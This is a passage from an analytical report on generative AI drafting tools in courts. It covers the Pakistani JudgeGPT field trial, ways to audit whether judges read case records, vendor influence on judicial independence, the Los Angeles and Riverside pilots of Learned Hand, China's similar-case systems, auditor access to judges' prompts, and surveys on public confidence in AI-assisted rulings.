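Subtracting the second change removes national trends, such as a new Supreme Court ruling that makes reversals rarer everywhere. Three years into the surge, the share of civil appeals that the two courts dismissed before judges considered the merits was 6 to 7 percentage points higher. The share of appeals in which they reversed the lower court or sent the case back was 4 to 7 points lower.

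The study measures caseload rather than reading, and it doesn't show which outcomes were right. Still, people with no connection to immigration lost appeals they would probably have won in a quieter year. The study also provides the best argument for drafting tools, since Huang found that the same courts had overturned more rulings when they had more time. A tool that saved judges time could restore some of the lost scrutiny if they spent that time on the cases.

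### How the JudgeGPT trial worked

Pakistan's courts have much less time than American ones. The country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and 2.26 million cases were pending in 2024. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report the first large field experiment on generative AI in a national court system, which they ran in Pakistan. They built an assistant called JudgeGPT and randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges from 118 districts to three groups. The judges had volunteered and made up about half of all trial judges in the country.

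| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use the tool in judicial work |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | General course on technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | The same general course |

The groups differ in size because the judicial academy that hosted the trial wanted more judges to get both the tool and the targeted course. The group that got both started in three waves, in March 2024, September 2024 and February 2025. The other two groups started with the last wave.

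JudgeGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge asked a question, the software chose search terms and searched 128,292 court rulings and 943 statutes. It passed the ten best-matching passages, each several hundred words long, to the language model, which wrote an answer with footnotes that the judge could open to read the passages. The search matched keywords, so it could miss a relevant precedent that was worded differently, and a judge who relied on it alone would have had no reason to look for that precedent.

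The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, plus assignments. Judges practised using JudgeGPT for research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check its answers against the sources. The general course covered subjects such as legal search tools, machine learning and bias in AI, but not how to use JudgeGPT.

After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, about four times as many as those with the generic course. Some of these prompts were for the targeted course's five assignments that required AI, but the assignments can't explain the whole gap, because it kept growing long after the course ended. The number of people using the tool later fell, from 692 in March 2025 to 234 of 1,531 account holders in May 2026.

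In the follow-up survey, 55% of the control group said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week, presumably through public chatbots. The trial therefore compares judges who had a purpose-built tool with a group in which many judges used other AI tools.

### Whether courts resolved more cases

Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district, not by judge. The researchers therefore calculated the share of each district's judges who had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in the first wave, and tested whether districts with a higher share resolved more cases in 2024. In simplified form, their model is

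cases resolved = β × (share of judges trained) × (1 in 2024, 0 before) + district effect + year effect

The district effect controls for lasting differences between districts, and the year effect controls for changes that affect all districts equally. The estimate of β is 9,239 cases. In the median district, where 20% of judges were in the first wave, this means 0.20 × 9,239 ≈ 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% of the average.

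This result is less secure than the results on use. The volunteers who got the tool first were chosen at random, but a district's share also depends on how many of its judges chose to volunteer. If courts with many volunteers were also making other improvements in 2024, the estimated effect of JudgeGPT would include the effect of those improvements. Somewhat reassuringly, Mehmood and colleagues found no significant differences beforehand between districts with high and low shares.

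The number of cases resolved nationally also rose sharply, from 1.8 million in 2022 to 3.3 million in 2023 and nearly 5 million in 2024, when the number of resolved criminal cases almost doubled. The year effect removes this surge only if it affected all districts equally. The data cover only one year after the training began, and the share excludes a second wave of 492 judges who got the tool during that year.

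The size of the effect is also hard to believe. An average district has about 20 judges, so a 20% share is about four judges. Each of them would have had to resolve about 460 extra cases in the year, roughly a third more than usual. They each sent the tool about 200 prompts over a similar period, or more than two extra cases per prompt. Judges may have reused templates or learned to write faster, but such a large gain from such light use suggests that the estimate includes something besides the tool's effect.

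The data may also contain a mistake. The paper's summary statistics list the share of trained judges as averaging 1.68 and reaching a maximum of 48, although a share can't exceed 1. This could be a harmless labelling error, but if the main analysis used these numbers, the paper's interpretation of the 6.3% figure would be wrong. A separate analysis using the number of trained judges also found an increase, with weaker statistical support.

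The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), lists case resolution as a secondary outcome, to be studied if the data became available. The primary outcomes included use of the tool, judges' opinions of it and the quality of their judgments. Another year of court statistics, corrected for the number of volunteers, would be a better test of whether the tool helped courts resolve more cases.

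### Whether the rulings were as good

Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1% at median exposure. The change is too small and uncertain to count as an improvement, and the lack of a rise is weak evidence about quality. Only about 19 in every 1,000 resolved cases led to an appeal, and nobody yet knows how many of those appeals succeeded. The figures also stop at the end of 2024, so they miss later appeals against rulings from that year.

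The researchers also studied about 4,000 written opinions. Their registered plan was to get a random sample of judgments from the judicial academy, but Pakistan's lower courts don't systematically digitise their judgments. Judges instead submitted opinions through the course and may have picked their better work. The main comparison of quality covers only 259 of the 1,559 judges.

A language model compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training, with no indication of which came first. It preferred the later opinion about 59% of the time for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. The statistical evidence for this difference is weak, and a joint test of both JudgeGPT groups could not rule out that the tool had no effect.

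Two Pakistani lawyers checked the model's scoring on 90 pairs of opinions. Excluding ties, the model agreed with the lawyers 70.6% of the time and the lawyers agreed with each other 73.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On this task, the model could therefore stand in for one lawyer nearly as well as the other lawyer could.

However, the model and the lawyers judged the opinions as pieces of writing and reasoning, without the case files. An opinion that ignored a key witness could still win the comparison if it was clear and well organised. Language models are good at writing clear text from incomplete information, so this score is a poor test of whether judges still read the record.

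### What judges asked the tool

The chat logs are the trial's most direct evidence on attention. A language model sorted the conversations of 805 judges by task. The table shows the average share of a judge's conversations in each category.

| Request | Average share |
|---|---|
| Answer a general legal question | 39.7% |
| Improve text the judge had written | 16.7% |
| Write new text | 15.2% |
| Find statutes or cases | 11.8% |
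| Help decide a specific case | 7.8% |
| Summarise or answer questions about a supplied document | 4.2% |
| Translation, critique, personal use and other | 4.6% |

The model also sorted conversations by how much of the thinking the judge delegated to the tool. On average, 18.1% were what the researchers call substantive delegation, in which the judge asked the tool to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the opinion with little guidance. In one example, a judge described a dispute between two brothers over a business linked to their late father and asked what the "fate of case" should be. Half of the judges delegated in 12.5% of their conversations or less, while at least one delegated in all of them.

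These shares could be too high or too low. The model that sorted the conversations was given only the judges' prompts, not JudgeGPT's answers or what the judges did next. A judge who asks who should win may already have decided and want to test the decision. One judge asked whether a plaintiff has to appear in person when filing a new family case. The researchers use this as an example of a general legal question, but if the point was disputed in a case before that judge, the answer could have settled it.

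At least half of the judges never asked for a summary, or for answers about a document they had supplied. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether people will stop reading the documents, as the British judge fears. Some American judges upload all the filings and ask for a timeline, but this kind of use was rare in Pakistan.

Targeted training shifted judges away from asking general legal questions and toward using AI to improve text and summarise. The researchers welcome this shift because models are more likely to invent law when they answer open questions. But while judges have already written the text they ask AI to improve, they may never read the documents it summarises for them. Training could therefore reduce invented citations and still lead judges to read less.

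### The same hours for more cases

In the follow-up survey, judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training reported spending about half an hour more a week on legal research than the control group, against an average of 16 hours. The margin of error is about two hours either way, so the true difference could be a small decrease or a small increase. Administrative hours, workload and work-life balance did not change significantly either. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that the judges did not resolve more cases simply by working longer.

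If that is right, judges spent less time on each case. Before the training, they reported about 16 hours a week of research and writing and 122 decisions a month, or about 34 minutes per decision. A third more decisions in the same hours would bring the average down to about 26 minutes. Judges reported total hours, so the survey can't show whether the eight-minute reduction came from less typing or less reading, and it would not distinguish between the two invented judges with 160-hour months.

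Spending less time per case may be justified in Pakistan. A case that waits for years gets no attention in that time, and a quicker decision could be better than a more careful one much later. This argument is weaker for a court with a short queue.

The results may also differ for newer tools. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* argues that the productivity gains are probably a minimum, because JudgeGPT ran on a model that predates the current generation of reasoning models. Better models would presumably save more time and make fewer mistakes, but they would also give judges less reason to open the sources, so the effect on attention could grow.

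### Measures an audit could use

JudgeGPT's records contained login times, internet addresses and chat histories. They show what judges asked but not what they read. An audit could collect more, although every measure of attention can mislead.

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sources opened | A judge relies on a precedent in a draft without opening it | The judge may know the case already, or open it and read one line |
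| Edits to drafts | A judge signs most drafts unchanged | The drafts may be good, and heavy editing may only change the style |
| Time on the record | Time in the case file falls after the tool arrives | The file may stay open over lunch, or the judge may read on paper |
| Order of reading | A judge opens the summary and never the briefs | A judge may click on the briefs just to create a record |

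Recording which sources are opened is the easiest measure to add to a tool like JudgeGPT, since the footnotes are already links. It works best as a test for neglect. If nobody in chambers opened any of the 12 cases cited in a draft, through the tool or a legal database, then probably nobody checked them. But the auditor can't tell from a record of all 12 being opened whether anyone read the relevant paragraphs.

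Edits are more informative when the auditor sorts them by substance. Changing "utilise" to "use" shows only that someone read the sentence, while removing a precedent because it concerned a different statute shows that they compared the draft with the law. An auditor could count only edits that change a fact, an authority, a reason or the outcome. A low count could still mean either that the judges were careless or that the drafts were good, and a planted-error test would help to distinguish the two.

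Time spent on the record means little without a baseline from before the tool was in use. The research attorneys who review default judgments in Los Angeles, for example, had about four seconds for each page of a typical debt file, so they can't have been reading everything even without AI. A tool that directed them to the two pages that mattered might reduce the total time spent on each file while increasing the useful attention it received.

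Reading a summary first can shape how a judge reads everything that follows. A judge who sees "the plaintiff's weak claim of bias" in a summary may look for weakness in the evidence. But a neutral timeline can make a confusing record easier to follow, so reading the summary first is not always a mistake. The auditor should compare similar cases and record whether the summary contained an evaluation or only a list of events.

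A court can avoid some of these problems by measuring whether rulings address the parties' arguments and evidence, as they should if the judge paid attention to them. Before seeing the ruling, an independent lawyer lists every argument and important piece of evidence in the briefs. A second lawyer then checks which of them the ruling answers. If the court makes the tool available in a randomly chosen half of its cases, it can compare the results with those from the other half. However, a language model can easily write a sentence on every argument even if the judge considered none of them.

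Levy's proposal avoids that weakness and would adapt well to drafting tools. A court takes a random sample of cases in which the judge relied on an AI summary and gives each one to a second judge, who reads the full record without seeing the summary or the first ruling. If the second judge reaches a different outcome in, say, 25 of 100 cases, the court needs to know how often two judges disagree when both read the full record. The summaries are probably a cause of the disagreement if that rate is only ten in 100, but probably not if it is also 25. The method is expensive, but a court could limit it to the kinds of case where a wrong outcome does the most harm.

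### Small choices behind a polished answer

Measures based on clicks and minutes don't capture how judges decide what deserves their attention. Judge Dominguez Braswell argues that judges make dozens of "micro-judgments" before they rule, such as which filing to read first, how to order the events and which facts matter most. Each one makes some conclusions easier to reach and others harder to see, so judges have made much of the decision before they sit down to rule.

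A judge who asks a current AI tool to analyse an issue gets a finished answer within seconds, without seeing how the framing, chronology and leading authorities were chosen. Dominguez Braswell considers these hidden choices far more dangerous than invented citations. A reader can catch an invented citation by looking it up, but a slanted chronology may contain only true statements.

Clerks' bench memos have always framed the issues and selected the authorities too, and Dominguez Braswell admits to being unable to reconstruct every small choice behind a ruling that started from one. But a judge can ask a clerk why the memo starts with the contract rather than the phone call, and a good clerk may object to the judge's view without being asked. The clerk has also read the record, whereas if the judge and the clerk both work from the same AI summary, perhaps nobody in chambers has read it.

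British judges disagreed about how much of this preparatory work matters. One wanted AI to write the three-quarters of a judgment that sets out the facts, the law and the arguments, leaving the judge to add the decision. Others saw writing as part of the thinking. A UK Supreme Court judge may have an assistant prepare a chronology, but one focus group participant reported returning to the individual documents when writing the judgment. The level of court explains some of the disagreement. On appeal, the facts are mostly settled and setting them out is tedious, but finding the facts is the main part of a trial judge's job, and one trial judge wanted humans to keep doing it.

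Nobody has shown that hidden choices in AI answers do more damage than invented citations. A court could test this by preparing two accurate summaries of the same closed case, one that opens with the plaintiff's best evidence and one that opens with the defendant's. It would give each summary, along with the full record, to a randomly chosen half of a group of judges. If the two halves ruled differently, the order of true facts alone would have changed outcomes. The court could also check whether the difference was smaller among judges who opened more of the record.

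### Using AI to find what a judge has missed

The same technology could draw attention to neglected material. One of the British judges pointed out that people searching documents tend to notice what confirms the answer they already have in mind. An AI search isn't influenced by the answer the judge expects unless the judge reveals it. Some models readily change their answers when a user argues back, so a judge who wants an independent search should ask for the evidence on both sides before mentioning a view.

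Dominguez Braswell proposes building checkpoints into the tools. Before offering any analysis, the tool would prompt the judge to frame the issue, then show that framing next to each party's. A judge whose framing followed one brief almost word for word might reconsider it. The tool could also flag arguments the judge had never opened and facts the judge was assuming without support in the record. It could save the judge's first impression and show it again at the end. If the judge's view hadn't changed, that might reflect well-founded confidence or a failure to test the view.

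Checkpoints could backfire. A tool that looks for gaps might lead a judge to material that neither party had raised, so Dominguez Braswell would confine it to the parties' submissions. Writing down a first impression could make a judge more attached to it. Judges will soon ignore a tool that flags 30 neglected points in every case, but a tool that flags only three has filtered them for relevance in a way judges can't see. Dominguez Braswell therefore wants checkpoints to present questions rather than conclusions, and courts to test them before assuming they work.

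That test could use closed cases in which lawyers have identified an important argument or document that is easy to overlook. Half of the judges would use a tool with checkpoints, and half would use the same tool without them. The examiner would count how many judges in each group addressed that argument or document, how long they took, and how many false leads they followed. Suppose 18 of 40 judges addressed it with checkpoints and 8 of 40 did so without them. The checkpoints would have helped about one judge in four, and the court could weigh that benefit against the extra time.

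A stored first impression also records how the judge was thinking, and Dominguez Braswell would protect it like a judge's private notes. If judges expect a superior or a journalist to read their first impressions, they may write down something safer than what they think, and an auditor could no longer tell from the record whether reading the case had changed their minds.

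## Contracts, logs and interviews: effects on judicial independence

Nobody can measure judicial independence directly, but an auditor can look for specific ways someone could use an AI tool to influence judges, and for signs that someone has done so.

| Source of influence | Evidence to examine | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's models, hidden instructions and updates | Contract, change records, repeated tests on closed cases | An update moves recommendations toward one kind of party |
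| Tools imposed by administrators or government | Purchasing files, budget and pay rules, interviews | Judges lose staff or pay if they don't use the tool |
| Pressure to conform to past decisions | Rules on departures, rulings before and after adoption | Judges stop making exceptions in unusual cases |
| Surveillance of individual judges | Records of who opened the logs, interviews | Someone with power over a judge's career has read the judge's prompts |

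Contracts and policies show what a vendor or superior could do, but auditors usually need interviews, access records or a comparison of rulings to find out whether anyone has done it.

### What the vendor controls

A vendor can affect rulings without speaking to a judge. It chooses the language model, decides when to replace it, and writes instructions that the software adds to every request without showing them to the judge. Even a harmless-sounding instruction, such as one to look for procedural defects first, could produce more drafts dismissing claims by people without lawyers.

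The contract should therefore let an auditor see the full instructions, the version of each model and a dated record of every change. A vendor may call its instructions a trade secret, as the vendor of COMPAS did with its formula, but an auditor can read them under a confidentiality agreement. Testing the tool's answers can't replace this access because, as Williams points out, tests without access to a system's inner workings find only the failures visible in its output, so they understate the true failure rate. For example, a test that included no lawsuits against a particular company would miss an instruction that matters only in those lawsuits.

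Auditors can test an update to a court's AI model by rerunning closed cases. Suppose a court reruns 200 old motions after an update, and the recommended outcome changes in 12 of them, 11 times in the defendant's favor. Some answers would have changed anyway, because language models vary from run to run, but chance alone should favor each side about equally. A split of 11 to 1 or more, in either direction, would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time. The update may have corrected an earlier bias toward plaintiffs, so lawyers would still have to read the 12 motions.

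A court also needs to be able to leave its vendor. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, a report to the UN General Assembly, the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers warns governments not to accept contracts under which they would lose access to their own data if they stopped paying a licence fee (Satterthwaite, 2025). A court that can't leave has little power to refuse an update it dislikes. An auditor can check whether a court is able to leave by asking it to export its data and run a week's work without the tool.

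### The Learned Hand pilots

Two large California courts are testing Learned Hand, an AI tool that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) describes contracts and emails that document the arrangements in unusual detail.

| | Los Angeles | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the agreement | About $314,000 | $10,000 |
| Users | Six judges and their research attorneys | Seven civil and probate attorneys |
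| Main work | Research, summaries, draft tentative rulings | Research memos, no tentative rulings |
| Possible expansion | Criminal, family and probate divisions | No criteria set |

The Los Angeles court announced a pilot for certain civil motions, but its contract also permits use on criminal motions to exclude evidence from a trial and motions for relief after a conviction. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, called the criminal motions his "greatest concern" because a mistake could send the wrong person to prison or let a guilty one go.

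The contract also permits use on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence they believe was affected by racial bias. Two judges who lead the criminal branch raised this possibility at a lunch for colleagues in March. A judge who was there recalled that they said the tool could generate tentative decisions on whether to deny a petition or let it proceed. Shlomo Klapper, Learned Hand's founder, and David Slayton, the court's executive officer, denied any such plan. A court spokesperson later confirmed that the contract allows it but said nothing had started.

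An auditor would have needed both the contract and the interviews to learn this. The contract doesn't record what senior judges told their colleagues, and two of the judges who described the lunch would speak only anonymously. Their accounts don't establish that the court will use the tool this way, so an auditor should also ask for the presentation and any written plans.

Judge Jessner, who chairs the Judicial Technology Advisory Committee, had only recently learned that the tool might be used beyond civil cases. She explained that ethical limits keep judges out of contract negotiations. This separation is sensible, but it left a judge with responsibility for technology unaware of what the court had agreed to. The court could keep judges out of price negotiations and still ask them to approve the list of permitted uses before the contract is signed.

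In Riverside, the vendor helped shape the list. Klapper suggested starting with a common civil motion and asked the court which motions "generate the most pain", giving the Racial Justice Act as an example. For criminal cases, the court proposed those with the largest paper records, such as challenges to death sentences. A vendor can properly try to sell more, and a tool might save the most time on large records, but choosing by workload can put the tool into the cases where a mistake does the most harm. Each time the court adds a type of case, an auditor should check whether judges made the decision and based it on test results.

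It is unclear whether either court has such results. Klapper argues that machines have an advantage over human judges because people can test them for bias. That argument is good when a vendor publishes its tests. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results when CalMatters reported in May 2026. The Los Angeles court evaluates the tool every quarter against the standards it applies to law clerks, such as accurate research and neutral writing. Officials would not describe in detail the criteria for expanding into criminal or family cases. Slayton said only that the court would wait until its leadership "is comfortable", which outsiders can't check.

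Neither court would tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs know about the testing, and the courts' policies require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document. A Los Angeles spokesperson said that the court tests the tool only on motions it has already decided, separately from live cases, although the contract allows live testing. Slayton has described judges using the tool to help draft tentative rulings, which fits the spokesperson's account only if those rulings are also for motions already decided. An auditor could settle this by comparing the case numbers and times in the usage log with the court's docket.

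A California court could easily hear a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and a tool that uses one of their models might favor the company that made it. To test for this, an auditor could run closed motions involving a technology company through the tool many times, half with an invented company's name and half with the name of one of the three. If the recommendations differed between the two names, the court should not use the tool in that company's cases.

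### Tools that judges can't refuse

Judges have traditionally chosen how to research a case, so they could argue that independence includes choosing their own AI tool. Popotas (2026), in *AI and Judicial Independence*, sets out the objections that similar litigants may get different treatment if every judge picks a different tool, and that confidential deliberations may end up on a company's servers. A single official platform avoids much of this, but if the government runs it, ministers could influence judges through its training data or design.

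New York centrally controls which AI tools its judges may use for court work. *AI and the Courts* (Lebovits, 2026) reports that the court system's technology division has removed ChatGPT from the approved list and blocked it on court devices. Judges also may not use the AI versions of Westlaw or Lexis for court work, even if they pay for them personally. These rules limit how judges work but don't require them to use AI. The New York State Unified Court System's policy even lets judges forbid their staff from using an approved product for a particular task.

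A tool can become compulsory in practice even if no rule requires it. Popotas mentions linking judges' pay to performance and cutting courts' budgets once they adopt AI. If a court removes half its research attorneys because a drafting tool saves time, a judge who distrusts the tool may have no other help. Liability can have a similar effect, because a judge who might have to pay for a wrong decision may find it safer to follow a recommendation than to explain an override. An auditor should therefore read the budget and the rules on pay and promotion as well as the AI policy, and ask judges in confidence what happened to colleagues who declined to use the tool.

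Administrators can also influence outcomes by controlling which judge gets which case. Satterthwaite warns that an allocation program could send cases against the government to judges who favor the government. In Poland, an automated system that is supposed to assign cases at random gave one judge 56 cases in a single draw, while others got few or none. A Warsaw court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the system is compatible with judicial independence, citing the fact that its source code has not been published.

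In March 2026, Advocate General Spielmann, an adviser to the Court of Justice, concluded that EU law allows random allocation of cases by computer if there are safeguards against arbitrary use and interference. He also concluded, as Popotas reports, that EU law forbids taking a case away from a judge without set criteria or stated reasons. His opinion does not bind the court.

An auditor can compare how cases were allocated with what random assignment would produce. If 100 cases are assigned at random and ten judges are equally likely to get any given case, each should get about ten, with a standard deviation of three. A judge with 25 would be far outside the normal range, though there may be an innocent explanation, such as a correction for earlier imbalances. Equal totals don't prove that a system is fair, because each judge could get ten cases while all the politically sensitive ones went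 to the same judge.

Satterthwaite mainly recommends that the judiciary itself be responsible for adopting any technology that might affect judges' decisions. Judges should get training in AI and have the authority to consult technologists, lawyers and the public about which systems to accept, if any. Courts should assess possible harms beforehand, consider less risky alternatives and publish key information about the systems they use. Satterthwaite also considers access to a human judge part of the right to an independent tribunal. These recommendations give auditors a useful standard, although they are not binding.

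The Los Angeles court formally meets the main recommendation because it bought the tool itself. Control by the judiciary protects judges from ministers, but not from their own court's managers. The court does less well on the other recommendations, since judges learned late what the contract permits and the court would not explain its criteria in detail.

### China's similar-case systems

China has gone furthest in using software to make judges decide alike. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), an article unrelated to the Pakistani tool of that name, describes the Same Type Case Reference system, which Chinese courts introduced in 2015. A judge uploads a complaint or hearing record, and the software finds comparable cases among millions of judgments. It can also suggest an outcome, calculate an expected sentence and draft the judgment. Accompanying rules require judges to decide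 consistently with earlier cases. The system is partly intended to strengthen supervision of ordinary judges and limit their discretion.

Other tools add pressure to conform. In some settings in Hangzhou, judges who disagree with an AI ruling must explain why in writing. In 2024, China's Supreme People's Court introduced FaXin, a national language model for legal work. According to Ferrari and colleagues, it alerts supervisors whenever a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, and the record is used in the judge's performance review. Their only source for the alerts and reviews is a forthcoming paper, so the claim needs confirmation, especially about how many courts work this way.

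There is a serious case for such systems. Two people in the same position should get the same result, and China's caseload has grown about 30-fold since 1978 while the number of judges has only tripled. Judicial independence was never meant to protect arbitrary decisions. Appeal courts also make judges conform, but usually by giving reasons the parties can read. A supervisor's alert is private and may affect the judge's career, and Chinese litigants can't see the data or software that shaped the judgment.

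Conformity can also reinforce itself. Suppose judges would depart from the usual outcome in 20 of every 100 cases, but drop half of these departures because of alerts. The database then records only ten departures. When a tool is trained on the new rulings, its recommendations appear better supported than they are because the data contain fewer departures than before.

To test for this pressure, an auditor can compare rulings before and after a court adopts a tool. Suppose the average sentence for a type of theft stays at 24 months, but the reduction for people who repaid the victim shrinks from six months to two. The average hides the fact that judges now give much less weight to repayment. The auditor should check whether the same happened in courts without the tool, because a change in the law could also explain the shift. If a court switches on alerts some time after introducing the recommendations,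 comparing departures from the recommendations before and after the alerts begin would help to separate fear of supervisors from the influence of the advice.

There is little direct evidence of what Chinese judges think. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, write that judges see the consistency of language models as a threat to their independence. They support this with figures for American judges, 9% of whom thought courts should use these models and 68% of whom were unsure. For China, they report deep concern among managers at the Shenzhen court, but these managers' worries may differ from those of the judges they supervise.

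How judges use a tool provides a little more evidence. Studies cited by Ferrari and colleagues find that System 206, Shanghai's assistant for criminal cases, is used mostly in simple, high-volume cases. Judges may not trust it with hard cases, or it may not work well on them. Confidential interviews could distinguish between these explanations, provided the interviewer has no connection with the judges' supervisors.

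### Judges' prompts as court records

Microsoft's Copilot Chat, the tool that New York's courts prefer, stores judges' prompts and its responses. Lebovits, a trial judge in Manhattan, advises colleagues to treat their prompts as "institutional records, not private notes". Ordinary users can't read one another's conversations, but court administrators may retrieve them for compliance checks, discipline, litigation or record-keeping.

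Lebovits bases this on Microsoft's terms for organisations, not on a court rule. The court system's October 2025 policy has no rules on how long to keep judges' prompts, who may read them or for what purpose. Williams also describes the prompts as records open to audit and disclosure, but cites Lebovits, so the claim has only one source. A New York court has given conditional protection to prompts that a litigant without a lawyer wrote while preparing a case, but that ruling doesn't settle whether a judge's prompts are protected.

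If a judge typed, "Draft an order denying the motion, but I'm not sure the witness was lying," the losing party would want to quote that on appeal, and a hostile superior could use it as evidence of weakness. Satterthwaite warns that where political leaders, organised criminals or powerful companies target judges, AI could make surveillance and manipulation much more effective. Outsiders can also profile judges from their published rulings. In 2019, France banned the use of such analysis to predict individual judges' behavior.

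An auditor can test for surveillance without reading any prompts. The system should record each time an administrator opens a judge's conversations, with the date and the reason. The auditor would then look for patterns, such as repeated access just after a judge ruled against the government.

Other tests require reading judges' prompts. The Pakistani trial could estimate how often judges delegated substantive work only because a language model read what they had typed. A court can't find out whether a judge is asking the tool who should win unless someone is allowed to read the prompts, but if too many people are allowed to, judges will censor themselves or move to a private account that leaves no court record.

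### Three ways to give an auditor access

A court could release only pooled data, such as the share of all conversations in which judges asked the AI for an outcome. Software can do the counting, so auditors don't need to read anything a judge wrote. This is the safest option for judges and would show whether a practice is becoming more common. However, a share of 5% could mean that every judge does it occasionally or that one judge does it constantly. Pooled data also can't connect a prompt to the ruling that followed.

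An average for a small group can reveal one judge's behaviour. Suppose ten judges ask for an outcome in 8% of their conversations on average. One retires, and the average for the other nine is 5%. If those nine haven't changed their habits, anyone who sees both averages can work out the retired judge's rate: (10 × 8) − (9 × 5) = 35%. A court should set a minimum group size and avoid publishing a new figure whenever a judge leaves.

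An auditor within the judiciary could read the prompts alongside the case file. Someone who knows judicial work is less likely to mistake a judge testing an argument for a judge handing over the decision, and the material would never leave the courts. But the auditor may depend on the people being audited for a salary or the next appointment, and an office that chose the tool would be reluctant to report that the choice was bad. A retired judge from another region, appointed for a fixed term with the right to publish findings, would be better placed to do the audit than the court's own technology division.

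Outside researchers working under confidentiality have less reason to protect the court, and usually know more about statistics. Pakistan's judicial academy has already worked with outside researchers who analysed hundreds of judges' chats. But giving more people access increases the risk of leaks, and a party might ask a court to order researchers to hand over their copies. The court can reduce the risk of leaks by requiring researchers to work on its computers and take away only tables. The court could also refuse access to anyone who had published an unwelcome result. To protect the researchers, the agreement should let the court remove confidential details from a report but not block its conclusions.

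These arrangements work best together. Much of an audit can be done with only times and case numbers, such as checking whether a judge recorded an outcome before requesting a draft. The court could routinely give the internal auditor this information and keep the text of prompts encrypted. The auditor would open the text only for a random sample of closed cases, after the time for appeal had passed, and would tell the judge. Outside researchers would recheck part of the sample with names removed, and the public would get pooled results.

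The hardest decision is what to do when an auditor finds that a judge has let the tool decide cases. The parties have a strong claim to know, since they may not have had a real hearing. But, as with penalties for invented citations, the threat of discipline could lead judges to hide their use of the tool. A reasonable compromise is to keep logs out of performance reviews and require referral to the judicial conduct body only for serious violations listed in advance, such as repeatedly adopting outcomes without reading the case. Some judges would still move to private accounts, so auditors would also need to conduct interviews and check chambers' other records.

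### Who should test the tools

Testing a tool on closed cases doesn't require anyone to read a judge's prompts, so a different body can do it. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang, Ho and colleagues, PNAS, July 2026) examines who should own and run tests of legal AI. It argues that the choice of institution affects the results because whoever runs a test has discretion over the tasks, test questions, settings, measures and products, and over how much to publish.

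Vendors can use these decisions to their advantage. When the Stanford study found errors in 33% of answers from a Thomson Reuters tool, the company replied that its own tests showed about 10%. Nobody outside can explain the difference, because the company hasn't published its test questions. Paxton AI advertised accuracy above 94% on a test that simple word-counting software gets nearly all right.

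| Who runs the test | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Money and technical skill | Can choose tasks and settings that favor their product |
| Law firms and other buyers | Know how people use the tools | Compete with one another, so they keep results private |
| Academics | Rigorous methods, no product to sell | Little money and limited access to commercial tools |
| Government and professional regulators | A duty to serve the public | Often lack technical expertise |

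Academics may have commercial ties too. The article's declaration of interests lists past consulting for a legal AI company and current advice to companies working on language models. These ties don't discredit the article's argument, but a court should require the same disclosure from anyone it asks to test a tool.

Guha and colleagues conclude that the best arrangement depends on how much money is available. With plenty, one independent institution could regularly test the whole market. Their model is the US standards agency NIST, which has tested face recognition products since 1994 on data it keeps private, so that vendors can't train their systems on the answers. With less money, a consortium could divide the work, with public bodies choosing the tasks, academics designing the tests, users providing funding and legal expertise, and vendors giving technical help. With very little, grants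 should go first to tests of tools for people who can't afford a lawyer.

The consortium looks most practical for courts. Courts are buyers but, unlike law firms, don't compete for clients, so they have much less reason to hide results from one another. Los Angeles and Riverside are separately testing the same product and could share a set of closed motions and a grading method. If two lawyers each spent half an hour checking each of 300 drafts, at $100 an hour, the grading would cost $30,000, or about a tenth of the Los Angeles contract. The vendor could answer technical questions but should not see the motions beforehand or choose the graders.

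A shared test could itself threaten independence if its answer key accepted only one of several permissible readings of the law. Vendors would adjust their tools to match the key, and judges in every participating court would see drafts that favor that reading. The consortium should therefore score only errors that competent lawyers agree on, such as a misquoted statute or a missing binding precedent, and report disputed questions separately. Judges from different courts should review the key, and any judge should be able to challenge an answer in it.

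## Surveys and survey experiments: effects on public confidence

People's trust in a court may not reflect how well its AI tools work or whether its judges read drafts before signing them. Researchers study this trust with surveys and survey experiments.

The studies measure perceived fairness, trust in a judge and confidence in courts, which are easy to confuse. Perceived fairness concerns one decision, and researchers typically ask how fair the judge's decision-making process was. Trust in a judge concerns whether people would rely on that judge's work. Confidence in courts concerns the institution, and pollsters usually ask how much confidence people have in "state courts" or "the Supreme Court". The three can change independently. A litigant may find a hearing fair but think the judge lazy, or lose trust in one judge without losing confidence in the courts.

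### How the experiments work

In a typical experiment, every participant reads a short case description with the same facts. Researchers randomly assign participants to read that a human judge decided the case, that an algorithm did, or that a human judge decided it after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. They call the last arrangement a hybrid procedure.

The fairness gap is the average rating of the human procedure minus that of the algorithm. In an experiment reported by Innovation Origins, a technology news site, human judges averaged 4.4 on a seven-point scale and AI judges slightly below 4. The share of the gap that a hybrid procedure closes is

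share closed = (hybrid − AI) / (human − AI)

If the human procedure scores 4.4, the algorithm 4.0 and the hybrid 4.3, the hybrid closes 75% of the gap.

The gap also depends on how the decision-maker treats people. In the same experiment, an AI judge that held a hearing and gave understandable decisions seemed as fair as a human judge who did neither.

### Human review closes the gap, even when it is brief

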